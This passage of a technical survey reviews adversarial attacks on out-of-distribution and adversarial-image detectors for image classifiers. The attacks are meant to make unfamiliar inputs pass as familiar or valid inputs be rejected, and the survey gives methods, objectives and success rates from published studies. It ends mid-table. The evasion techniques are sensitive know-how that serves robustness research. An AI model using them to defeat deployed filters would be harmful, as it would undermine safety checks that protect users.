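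The table shows results for four of the detectors. The third column is the share of attacked images each detector detected when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. The last column is the average perturbation size an attacker needed, first without the detector and then with it.

| Detector | Dataset | Detected if ignored | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05, then 2.26 |
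| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05, then 2.31 |
| Network on the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169, then 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies | MNIST | 75% | 2.05, then 3.68 |

The combined attack succeeded on every image against the first two detectors, on 81% against the third and on 98% against the last. But the third detector, which had the lowest attack success rate, also rejected 28% of clean images.

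The randomised detector uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much from run to run. It was the hardest to evade. On CIFAR-10, evading it required perturbations about five times as large, though still too small to see. The first combined attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a loss that was hard to optimise and replaced it with one that summed the classification loss over many randomised copies of the network. A detector can therefore withstand one combined attack and still be easy to evade with another.

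Attackers didn't need the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner tested the extra-class detector by giving the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of the defence, attacked the copy, and succeeded against the original 98% of the time.

Some detectors failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time, so no threshold could have made that detector useful. Another detector relied on an unusual statistical pattern in attacked MNIST images. The pattern came from the border pixels, which are almost always zero in MNIST but become slightly positive under attack. It disappeared on CIFAR-10 because those images have no such blank border.

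Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their experiments used small images and detectors from 2016 and 2017, so they don't rule out such a property. But they show that a detector's high detection rate against attacks that ignore it is poor evidence that it will catch attackers who know about it.

### Are adversarial images out-of-distribution?

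It isn't obvious that an OOD detector should catch adversarial images, even if it could. Lee and colleagues thought it should. They grouped OOD and adversarial inputs as "abnormal", described both as far from the training distribution, and proposed the Mahalanobis score to detect both.

They tested the detector on adversarial images from four attacks on the classifier, using a tenth of the test images to train the logistic regression that combines the layers' scores and the rest to evaluate it. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC ranged from 0.916 against DeepFool to 0.999 against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. A detector trained only on FGSM images detected the other three attacks with AUROCs of 0.781 to 0.989. None of the four attacks included the Mahalanobis score in its objective.

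Lee and colleagues also tuned a detector on FGSM images and tested it on real OOD images, since developers may have no OOD examples for tuning. The results bear on how similar adversarial and OOD images are. In the table, "rejected" means the share of OOD images the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| ID data | OOD data | Rejected, tuned on OOD images | Rejected, tuned on FGSM images |
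|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |

These results are for one network architecture, and another lost less. Adversarial images seem to overlap only partly with OOD images. If they were just another kind of OOD image, tuning on them should have worked about as well in every row. Karunanayake and colleagues also note that methods of this type use the same technique to detect both kinds of input but need different parameters for each, such as weights and thresholds, so a developer who wants to detect both may end up running two detectors.

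Chen and colleagues argue the opposite, that the detector should accept a slightly perturbed ID image because it is still ID. To support this, they attacked the classifier using PGD with a budget of 1/255 and counted how many of the resulting images the detectors rejected. At the thresholds used, the detectors accepted 95% of clean ID images, so a rejection rate of 5% would mean that a detector rejects attacked images as often as clean ones. The table also gives the share of real, unmodified OOD images that the same detectors rejected, averaged over six datasets.

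| Detector | CIFAR-10, attacked ID | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-100, attacked ID | CIFAR-100, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 10.8% | 48.3% | 0.06% | 18.3% |
| ODIN | 4.0% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.1% | 69.0% | 4.3% | 46.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 12.2% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 43.5% |

Five more detectors, most of them trained to resist attacks, gave similar results. The nine detectors rejected 4% to 13% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 0.06% to 8% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the softmax detector rejected far fewer attacked images than clean ones, so the attack made the images look more familiar to it as well as changing their predicted labels.

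Chen and colleagues take these low rates as a sign that adversarial images are closer to ID than to OOD data. The best evidence for this is the outlier exposure result on CIFAR-10, where the detector rejected nearly all real OOD images but only about an eighth of the attacked ones. The softmax result on CIFAR-100 is much weaker evidence, since that detector also accepted more than four fifths of the real OOD images. The attack budget also matters, since Lorenz and colleagues could distinguish most PGD images from clean ones with the Mahalanobis score when the budget on CIFAR was eight times as large.

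Whether an image is in-distribution (ID) depends on whether one defines ID by class or by likelihood, so rejection rates can't settle the question. The practical disagreement is about the detector's purpose.

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) agree with Chen and colleagues. They argue that treating adversarial ID images as OOD leads to incorrect OOD predictions and needless alarms, and they train their detector to distinguish adversarial ID images from OOD ones.

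Lorenz and colleagues accept that adversarial images are in-distribution but still want OOD detectors to catch them, because a deployed classifier needs protection from both adversarial and OOD inputs. They propose testing every new detector against at least standard attacks on the classifier, with attacks tailored to the detector as the last and hardest stage.

They also suggest comparing heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the classifier's decision, to tell an adversarial image from its original when both are ID. They found that attacks often shift these regions, but for DeepFool many of the heatmaps hardly changed. The comparison also requires the original image, which a deployed system doesn't have.

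The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues treats robust OOD detection and unified robustness as separate research programmes. Robust OOD detection requires the detector to accept an attacked ID image. In unified robustness, some methods keep the classifier's label correct under attack, while others detect and reject the attacked image. The survey gives practical reasons for a unified method, including lower computing costs and easier maintenance.

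These aims conflict for an attacked ID image. Suppose a detector works as Lee and colleagues intended and rejects any image that carries an adversarial perturbation. Misclassification attacks then fail, but an attacker can cause a false rejection just by adding such a perturbation to an ID image. Making the detector more reliable at catching attacks on the classifier therefore makes false rejections easier to cause.

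Which error is worse depends on what happens after a rejection. If a content filter sends rejected images to a human reviewer, rejecting an attacked image takes a little of the reviewer's time and prevents a wrong decision. For the car at the stop sign, a rejection may be nearly as harmful as a wrong label. In both cases, the best result is for the system to accept the image and label it correctly, but that requires a robust classifier, and adding a detector doesn't make the classifier robust.

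### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Much of the interest in detection came from the hope that detecting an attacked image would be easier than finding its right label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection's advantage is limited to roughly a factor of two in perturbation size, if computing time doesn't matter.

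Let F be the complete system, which outputs either a label or a rejection. Tramèr calls F robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- F accepts the unmodified x and labels it correctly.
- For every image within ε of x, F either gives the correct label or rejects.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. By the theorem, if F is robust at distance ε on some share of images, one can build a classifier with no reject option that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. The new classifier handles an input x̂, which may be an attacked image, as follows.

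1. Run F on x̂. If F accepts, output its label.
2. If F rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, let ε be 8/255 and suppose an attacker has changed a clean image x by at most 4/255 to get x̂. F accepts x and never gives a wrong label within 8/255 of it, so if F accepts x̂, its label is correct. If F rejects x̂, the search in step 2 will find an accepted image, because x itself is within 4/255 of x̂. The search might find a different accepted image first, but any image within 4/255 of x̂ is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so its label is also correct.

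Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The clean image corresponds to the original message, and the attacked image corresponds to the message with errors.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at distance ε by rejecting x̂ whenever some image within ε/2 of it has a different label. If the detector accepts an attacked image x̂ at distance ε from x, then every image within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂, including the image halfway between x̂ and x. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly because it is within ε/2 of x, so the label of x̂ is also correct. However, the detector also rejects clean images within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images can drop to the classifier's robust accuracy.

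Like the softmax detector, this detector rejects a band around each class boundary, and the two-class example gives the same factor of two. If a clean image has a margin of m and the detector requires a margin of at least t, the attacker has to move the margin by m to change the label and by m + t to get the wrong label accepted. The detector accepts the clean image only if t is at most m, so m + t is at most 2m.

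In a real network, the margin doesn't change at a constant rate, and a detector can more than double the perturbation needed to attack its classifier, as the randomised detector did on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that a more robust classifier could, in principle, be built from that system.

Step 2 of the construction is far too slow to use, since it requires searching a vast number of images, and gradient methods aren't guaranteed to find the right one. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and a detector could still need much less computation to run. Tramèr argues that the result is informative anyway, because the construction needs no extra training data, and data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set,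 but accuracy on new images remains much lower. He doesn't claim to have proved that extra computation can't help.

The theorem also gives a quick check on published claims. Tramèr took 14 detection defences, worked out how robust a classifier each one implied, and compared this with the best robust classifiers of the time at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, including the detector of Lee and colleagues, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed. The results reported for that detector imply at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Tramèr considers it far more plausible that the papers' attacks were too weak than that the papers had unknowingly achieved a breakthrough in robust classification, since most had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and other researchers had already broken several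 of the defences.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, closely match the factor of two. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

For a classifier with an OOD detector, the theorem covers only misclassification. It doesn't consider OOD inputs, so it places no limit on resistance to false acceptance. It also counts the rejection of an attacked ID image as a success, as Lee and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues count that rejection as an error, so under their standard the system has to accept every image within ε of x and label it correctly. The detector then gives no advantage on ID images, and the task becomes ordinary robust classification at the full distance ε.

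## How can an out-of-distribution input be made to pass as familiar?

False-acceptance attacks usually succeed against detectors that were not trained to resist them. Small perturbations are the best-studied method. An attacker can also blur an image, change its colours, generate a new one or adjust a whole batch.

### Why it is often easy

A softmax detector accepts an input when any one of the K class probabilities reaches τ, so the attacker can aim for whichever class is easiest to reach. The attacker has the same choice with energy and Mahalanobis scores, because one large logit is enough for a high energy score and features close to one class mean are enough for a high Mahalanobis score. A false-rejection attacker, however, has to keep the scores of all K classes low at once.

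The choice of target class can matter a lot. Sehwag and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks and perturbed OOD images by up to 8/255 towards a target class. When they started from random noise, 87.9% of the images were classified as the target if it was chosen at random, but only 7.1% if it was the class the classifier had considered least likely. For VOC12, a set of everyday photographs, the figures were 54.9% and 11.3%. This test had no detector, but it suggests how much an attacker gains by avoiding the difficult classes. The starting image matters too. With random targets, the attack succeeded on only 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, the kind the classifier had trained on.

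Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced the high confidence of networks on unfamiliar inputs to the way common networks work. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

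$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

As the factor t grows, the scaled input tx eventually stays in a single region, where the logits are tVx + a. The gaps between them grow in proportion to t, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1 unless two classes tie exactly. For example, if the logits are (0.2t, 0.1t, 0), the confidence is 0.37 at t = 1, 0.67 at t = 10 and 0.99 at t = 50.

Pixel values have a maximum, so t can't grow forever. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that images therefore can't reach arbitrarily high confidence this way. The result shows that nothing in the structure of such a network lowers its confidence as inputs become less familiar, but it doesn't prove that an attack on a particular image will succeed.

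### An early demonstration

Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers: ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier, which is trained to give uniform probabilities to synthetic OOD images. They set the thresholds to accept 95% of ID images. The attack ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss to push each OOD image towards a randomly chosen class. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each detector accepted, with perturbation budgets on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

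| Source of OOD images | ODIN, budget 8 | ODIN, budget 16 | Calibrated, budget 8 | Calibrated, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Random noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

Without an attack, ODIN rejected more than 78% of the images from every source. It succeeded against perturbed noise with one network architecture, but with another it accepted nearly all of the noise images.

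The calibrated classifier probably looks more robust because the attack on it was weak. The acceptance rate for attacked images stayed well below 100% even when the perturbation had no size limit, which would let an attacker replace the image with a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph. The detector accepts those photographs 95% of the time, so better inputs existed and PGD didn't find them. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the model's gradients gave the attack too little information.

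Their attack on Clarifai's content moderation service started from 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that the service rated as safe. With an average of 3,000 queries, it made the service assign every image to each of the four other categories, such as "explicit" and "gore", with a mean confidence of 0.7. They printed the custom traffic signs with perturbations of any size inside a fixed area, and the signs got the intended label in 95.2% of attempts. These two tests measured confident wrong labels and did not include a separate OOD detector.

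### Large pretrained models

Large models pretrained on huge datasets are much better at separating near-OOD images from ID ones. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether this also makes them harder to fool, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Three of the detectors used a large vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Without an attack, the best of them had an AUROC of 0.980, above a human benchmark of about 0.96.

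The fourth detector used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. It needs no training on the ID images, only two lists of class names:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \max_i \mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{ID name}_i) - \max_j \mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{OOD name}_j)$$

This detector is given the names of the OOD classes in advance, an advantage most detectors lack. Fort attacked each score directly, taking up to 30 small gradient steps on each of 128 OOD images, and left the ID images unmodified.

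| Score | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

When each pixel value was changed by at most one step, three of the four detectors ranked attacked OOD images above real ID images more often than not. The relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to each class, degraded the least. Averaging this score over two models raised the AUROC under attack to 0.786, from 0.698 and 0.685 for the models individually.

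These gains may not carry over to other data. When the OOD images were SVHN house numbers, the attack lowered the relative Mahalanobis score from 0.972 to 0.432 and the ordinary one from 0.994 to 0.345. House numbers are easier than CIFAR-10 images to distinguish from CIFAR-100, but under attack both scores did worse on house numbers than on CIFAR-10.

The attack is also weaker when it can change only the original low-resolution image. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels and were enlarged to 384 × 384 for the transformer. In the main experiments, the attack changed the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values to adjust. When Fort restricted the attack to the original pixels, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 0.931. A budget of 1/255 therefore limits an attacker much more if they can submit only a small image than if they can submit a full-size one.

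### Corruptions chosen by query

The attacks so far required gradients or estimates of them. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also tests an attacker who sees only the detector's score. For each OOD image, this attacker applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity, and submits whichever of the 75 altered versions the detector scores as most familiar.

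They compared this attack with PGD at a budget of 8/255, and with a combined attack that picks the best corruption and then adds a PGD perturbation. PGD and the combined attack require white-box access. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that each CIFAR-10 detector accepts, averaged over six OOD datasets, when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| Detector | Unmodified | Best corruption | PGD | Both |
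|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 50.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ODIN | 21.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 27.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 99.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 56.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Corruptions work partly because they give each image 75 tries. If each version had an independent 3.7% chance of passing the outlier exposure detector, at least one version would pass for 94% of images. The measured figure is lower, presumably because versions of the same image tend to pass or fail together. On CIFAR-100, the same method accepted 49.2% of unmodified OOD images, and choosing the best corruption for each raised the acceptance rate to almost 100%.

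Combining the two attacks adds little against detectors that PGD already defeats, but it helps more against detectors trained to resist small perturbations. One of these, ACET, accepted 74.5% of images under PGD and 96.9% under the combined attack.

PGD did better against ODIN here than in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, where ODIN accepted 69% to 82% of attacked photographs at the same budget. The objective may be part of the reason. Instead of choosing a target class, Chen and colleagues maximised

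$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j} - \bar z$$

where z̄ is the average logit. Once one logit dominates, this is roughly the largest logit minus the average. At a temperature T of 1,000, ODIN's score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

so it depends on the same difference. Maximising the first quantity therefore nearly maximises ODIN's score. An attack on the cross-entropy loss has little left to gain once the target's ordinary softmax probability is close to 1, even though ODIN's score could still rise.

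### Searching through natural variations

A small pixel perturbation is an unlikely event outside an attack. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, looked for failures among more natural images. Their attacker controls a few settings u of an image generator g and sees only the detector's score. They used three kinds of generator:

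- The first rotates, shifts, scales and shears an existing OOD image.
- The second changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- The third is a StyleGAN2 network, trained on the OOD dataset, which turns 64 numbers into a new image of the same kind.

A rotated or recoloured house number is still a house number, so these changes can be large without making the image ID. But a large space of settings has many local peaks where a simple search would get stuck. Yoon and colleagues therefore sampled settings with a probability that increases with the score:

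$$P(u) \propto e^{s(g(u))/T}$$

The sampler proposes a random change to u. It always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which lets it leave a local peak. After 2,000 steps, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring image. The AUROC values are for CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and SVHN as out-of-distribution data. The attack with small perturbations also used only the score, with a budget of about 2.6/255.

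| Detector | Unmodified | Small perturbation | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

All four detectors perform very well on unmodified images, but each has a different weakness. ACET resisted small perturbations well but not geometric changes. CSI, which combines several scores computed from self-supervised features, was weak against small perturbations but resisted geometric changes well, probably because its training used similar geometric and colour changes. Even so, its AUROC fell to 0.484 on generated images when the OOD data were photographs of celebrities' faces.

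The images found by the search also show which features can lead a detector to accept an unfamiliar input. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence, and ACET tended to accept faces with a particular expression. Images that fooled one detector often fooled others built in a similar way, but outlier exposure and CSI each rejected the worst-case images found for the other. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can therefore expect an attack to work against some detectors and fail against others.

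### Generated images with a chosen label

In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) require the attacker to make the detector accept an image and also make the classifier give it a label chosen in advance. The attacker uses a ready-made generator of human or cartoon faces and adjusts only the generator's random input vector. The result is a new face that the system labels, for example, "airplane". With white-box access, the attacker follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. With black-box access, the attacker searches without gradients, using up to 25,000 queries.

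The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network and human faces. The first column of figures gives each detector's false-acceptance rate on ordinary OOD images.

| Detector | Accepted, no attack | Success, white-box | Success, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 55.0% | 96% | 45% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.1% | 44% | 35% |
| ATOM | 0.01% | 86% | 23% |

Each success rate comes from only 100 attempts, ten per class, and a low rate is not good evidence of robustness. When the attack used cartoon faces against outlier exposure, it succeeded 13% of the time with white-box access and 63% with black-box access. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box gradient search must have missed many images that would have worked. Changing the optimiser also raised white-box success against ATOM from 86% to 99%.

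The success rate also varied between classes. In the black-box attack on ATOM, it averaged 23% but ranged from zero for the hardest class to 80% for the easiest. An attacker who doesn't care which label the input gets would therefore succeed more often than the average.

### Batches that match the real data

Some detectors examine a whole batch of inputs and test whether it comes from the same distribution as the ID data. To evade these, an attacker who controls the batch can adjust all its images together. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, did this by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets are. For a set A of attacked images and a set N of natural ones, its square is

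$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(n,n')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,n)}$$

Here k measures how similar the features of two images are, and the bars denote averages over pairs. If images in A are as similar to those in N as they are to one another, the MMD is close to zero.

Matching the features of one network layer may not fool a detector that uses another. In a test with attacked in-distribution images, matching the fifth layer cut the detection rate at that layer to 3%, but a detector using the fourteenth layer still caught every batch. Kaya and colleagues therefore summed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) over all layers.

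The attack also worked on data that had really changed. Before the attack, one detector always detected when batches of 100 aircraft photographs switched from the Boeing 737 to the Boeing 747. After the attack, it never did, even with 300 photographs. The same happened with a detector for images corrupted by snow. Larger batches do help the defender. In the test with attacked in-distribution images, one detector caught 78% of attacks when it had 2,000 attacked images, half of them for tuning.

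The attack also worked on ReAct, an OOD detector that evaluates each image separately by capping unusually large features and then computing the energy score. ReAct accepted 19% of unmodified SVHN images and 95% of those perturbed by up to about 2.6/255. It also accepts 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images.

Attacks that push the score as high as possible often make OOD images look more familiar than real ID images, which is why some AUROC values above are close to zero. A defender could also reject suspiciously high scores, but that would be less useful against this attack, which is designed to make the images look typical.

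### When nobody is attacking

When the detector in a traffic-sign system accepts a perturbed mailbox, the classifier labels it as a sign, such as "speed limit 70" in an example from Chen and colleagues. The rest of the car's software receives an ordinary accepted label, with nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

An unmodified mailbox can cause the same error. Sehwag and colleagues mention reports that software London's Metropolitan Police used to find nudity in photographs kept flagging desert scenes, which are common as wallpapers, although nobody had designed them to fool it.

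Accidental and deliberate acceptance need separate measurements because reducing one may not reduce the other. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the softmax detector accepted about half of the OOD images before PGD altered them, so the attack caused only about half of its errors. Outlier exposure cut accidental acceptance to 3.7%, but the detector still accepted nearly every image after PGD.

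An attacker who can query the detector and doesn't mind which image gets through can also submit unperturbed OOD images until the detector accepts one. If it accepts 3.7% of ordinary OOD images, this takes about 27 tries on average.

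## How can a valid input be made to be rejected, and is that harder?

In theory, false rejection should be harder to cause than false acceptance, because the attacker has to keep every class's score low instead of raising just one. Experiments support this for some detectors and datasets but not for others.

### Pushing the output towards uniform

To get an ID input past a softmax-based detector's threshold from above, Chen and colleagues use PGD to minimise the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the class probabilities:

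$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i$$

This loss is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. Its derivative with respect to the logit z_i is p_i − 1/K, so an attacker reduces it by lowering the logits of classes with probability above 1/K and raising the others. For the logits (4, 1, 0) from the earlier three-class example, the derivatives are 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32, so the attacker lowers the logit of A and raises those of B and C.

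This objective suits the softmax score, which depends only on the differences between logits, but it can fail against the energy score. If the attack only raises the logit of B from 1 to 4, the softmax confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.50, but the energy score rises from 4.07 to 4.70, so an energy detector would be less likely to reject the image. To make an energy detector reject it, the attacker has to lower the logits.

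Chen and colleagues attacked ID and OOD images in the same test, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. The table shows the FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Traffic signs, no attack | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.67 | 99.98 | 1.13 | 97.59 |
| ODIN | 25.76 | 93.45 | 1.42 | 75.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 31.01 | 89.75 | 1.31 | 100.00 |
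| Outlier exposure | 4.47 | 99.99 | 0.02 | 25.85 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.17 | 99.02 | 0.02 | 14.14 |

Outlier exposure with ODIN was the best of these detectors on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but the attack raised its FPR95 from 4.17% to 99.02%. A different threshold would not have helped much, because even at the best one the average of its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates was 47.8%, compared with 50% for a detector that accepts everything. The attack was less effective against the traffic-sign version at this budget, but at 2/255 that version's FPR95 was already 89.9%.

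These figures don't show how much each attack contributed. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, and here those images are attacked too. Suppose the attack lowers every ID score from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises every OOD score from 0.5 to 0.7. A deployed system with τ fixed at 0.8 would reject all the ID images and accept none of the OOD ones. FPR95 would be measured with τ lowered to 0.6 and come out at 100%, even though the deployed system's only errors would be false rejections. Chen and colleagues also plotted the scores for outlier exposure, with SVHN as the OOD data. Both attacks worked there, moving the confidence on ID images towards 0 and the confidence on SVHN images towards 1.

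### What a false rejection costs

In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign example, the classifier may still label the perturbed sign correctly, but the car doesn't brake because the system doesn't act on the labels of rejected images.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on every record makes the hospital order unnecessary tests, which may overload it. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the correct diagnoses. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), notes that staff may also start to ignore the model if all its predictions look unreliable.

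Attackers can cause rejections without changing the inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes attacks that poison the training data so that many inputs later trigger the fallback, which makes the system less available or more dependent on costly human work.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

Some attacks deliberately leave every predicted label unchanged. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack classifiers that give no prediction when their confidence is low. Their attack, ACE, makes correct predictions less confident and wrong ones more confident.

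1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class.
2. Take one step of size ε that lowers the confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong.
3. If the step changes the predicted label, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.
4. If the label still changes, leave the image alone.

All the images are in-distribution, but only the attack on correct predictions aims to cause false rejection. The attack on wrong predictions gets images that the classifier already misclassifies past the threshold, so that they are accepted.

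Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet classifier with 77.7% accuracy, using white-box access and a budget of 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. Accuracy didn't change, but nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were now wrong. This is close to the worst possible result, since only about 22% of predictions were wrong overall. Averaged over all thresholds, the error rate among accepted images rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. An attacker who had no access to the model's weights and computed gradients on ten other networks raised this error rate to 18.5% with the same budget.

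ACE can use smaller perturbations than a misclassification attack because no image has to cross a class boundary. It partly succeeds as soon as one wrong prediction outranks a correct one. A company that monitors only its model's accuracy wouldn't notice the attack. However, the attacker has to know which predictions are correct, or have another model that can guess.

Some of the tested perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary image file. A budget of 0.00005 is about a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding to whole pixel values would erase the change. Only an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network could use a perturbation this small.

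ACE still worked against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output, the selector, trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version had an error rate of 0.67% on the images it accepted. Attacking the selector raised this to 7.72%, but attacking the softmax score raised it to 8.29%, even though the selector still made the decisions. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the softmax score lets the attack target the distance to the class boundary more directly.

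*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes an attack that lowers a classifier's confidence using only queries. It narrows the gap in confidence between the predicted class and the runner-up without changing the prediction. On a traffic-sign classifier with 97.2% accuracy, it cut average confidence from 0.98 to 0.59 with about 200 queries per image. Methods for detecting adversarial images were also less effective against this attack than against an ordinary misclassification attack. On the same classifier, for example, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 0.837 instead of 0.955.

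If the detector's threshold is below 0.5, narrowing the gap between the top class and one rival class may not be enough to get the input rejected. The attacker then has to spread the probability over more classes, as Chen and colleagues do.

### Why rejection might be harder

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) tested a prediction by Dietterich and Guyer. Their "familiarity hypothesis" is that scores such as the maximum logit detect an unfamiliar image by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. If so, an attacker can get an unfamiliar image accepted by adding features of any known class, but has to hide all the familiar features of a known image to get it rejected. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expected that it would be "very easy to raise the logit score of at least one class", but said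 only that it might be possible to lower enough logits to cause a false rejection.

The argument holds exactly for the maximum logit but is weaker for the softmax score, since raising a single rival can halve the confidence.

Enevoldsen and colleagues tried several objectives:

| Objective | Formula | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i z_i$ | both attacks |
| 2-norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$ | both attacks |
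| Log softmax | $\log \max_i p_i$ | false acceptance |
| Sum of exponentials | $\sum_i e^{z_i}$ | false rejection |

A false-rejection attack minimises the objective that a false-acceptance attack maximises. Minimising the maximum logit pushes down only the largest logit, and a single-step attack can't adjust when another becomes the largest. Minimising the 2-norm pulls all the logits towards zero, the largest most strongly, so it raises any that are negative. The sum of the logits' exponentials keeps falling as logits become negative. The logarithm of this sum is the energy score with T = 1, so minimising the sum also directly attacks an energy detector. No objective was clearly the best for both attacks.

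The classifier was trained on 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, and the other 180 served as unfamiliar data. Without an attack, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.83.

### Informed and uninformed attackers

Enevoldsen and colleagues call an attacker "informed" if the attacker knows whether each image is ID. Informed attackers raise the scores of OOD images only, or lower the scores of ID images only. Uninformed attackers have to apply the same attack to every image. Both kinds have white-box access to the network.

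For informed attackers, false acceptance was easier. The table gives the AUROC under each attack, with the budget in brackets.

| Informed attack | One step | Many steps |
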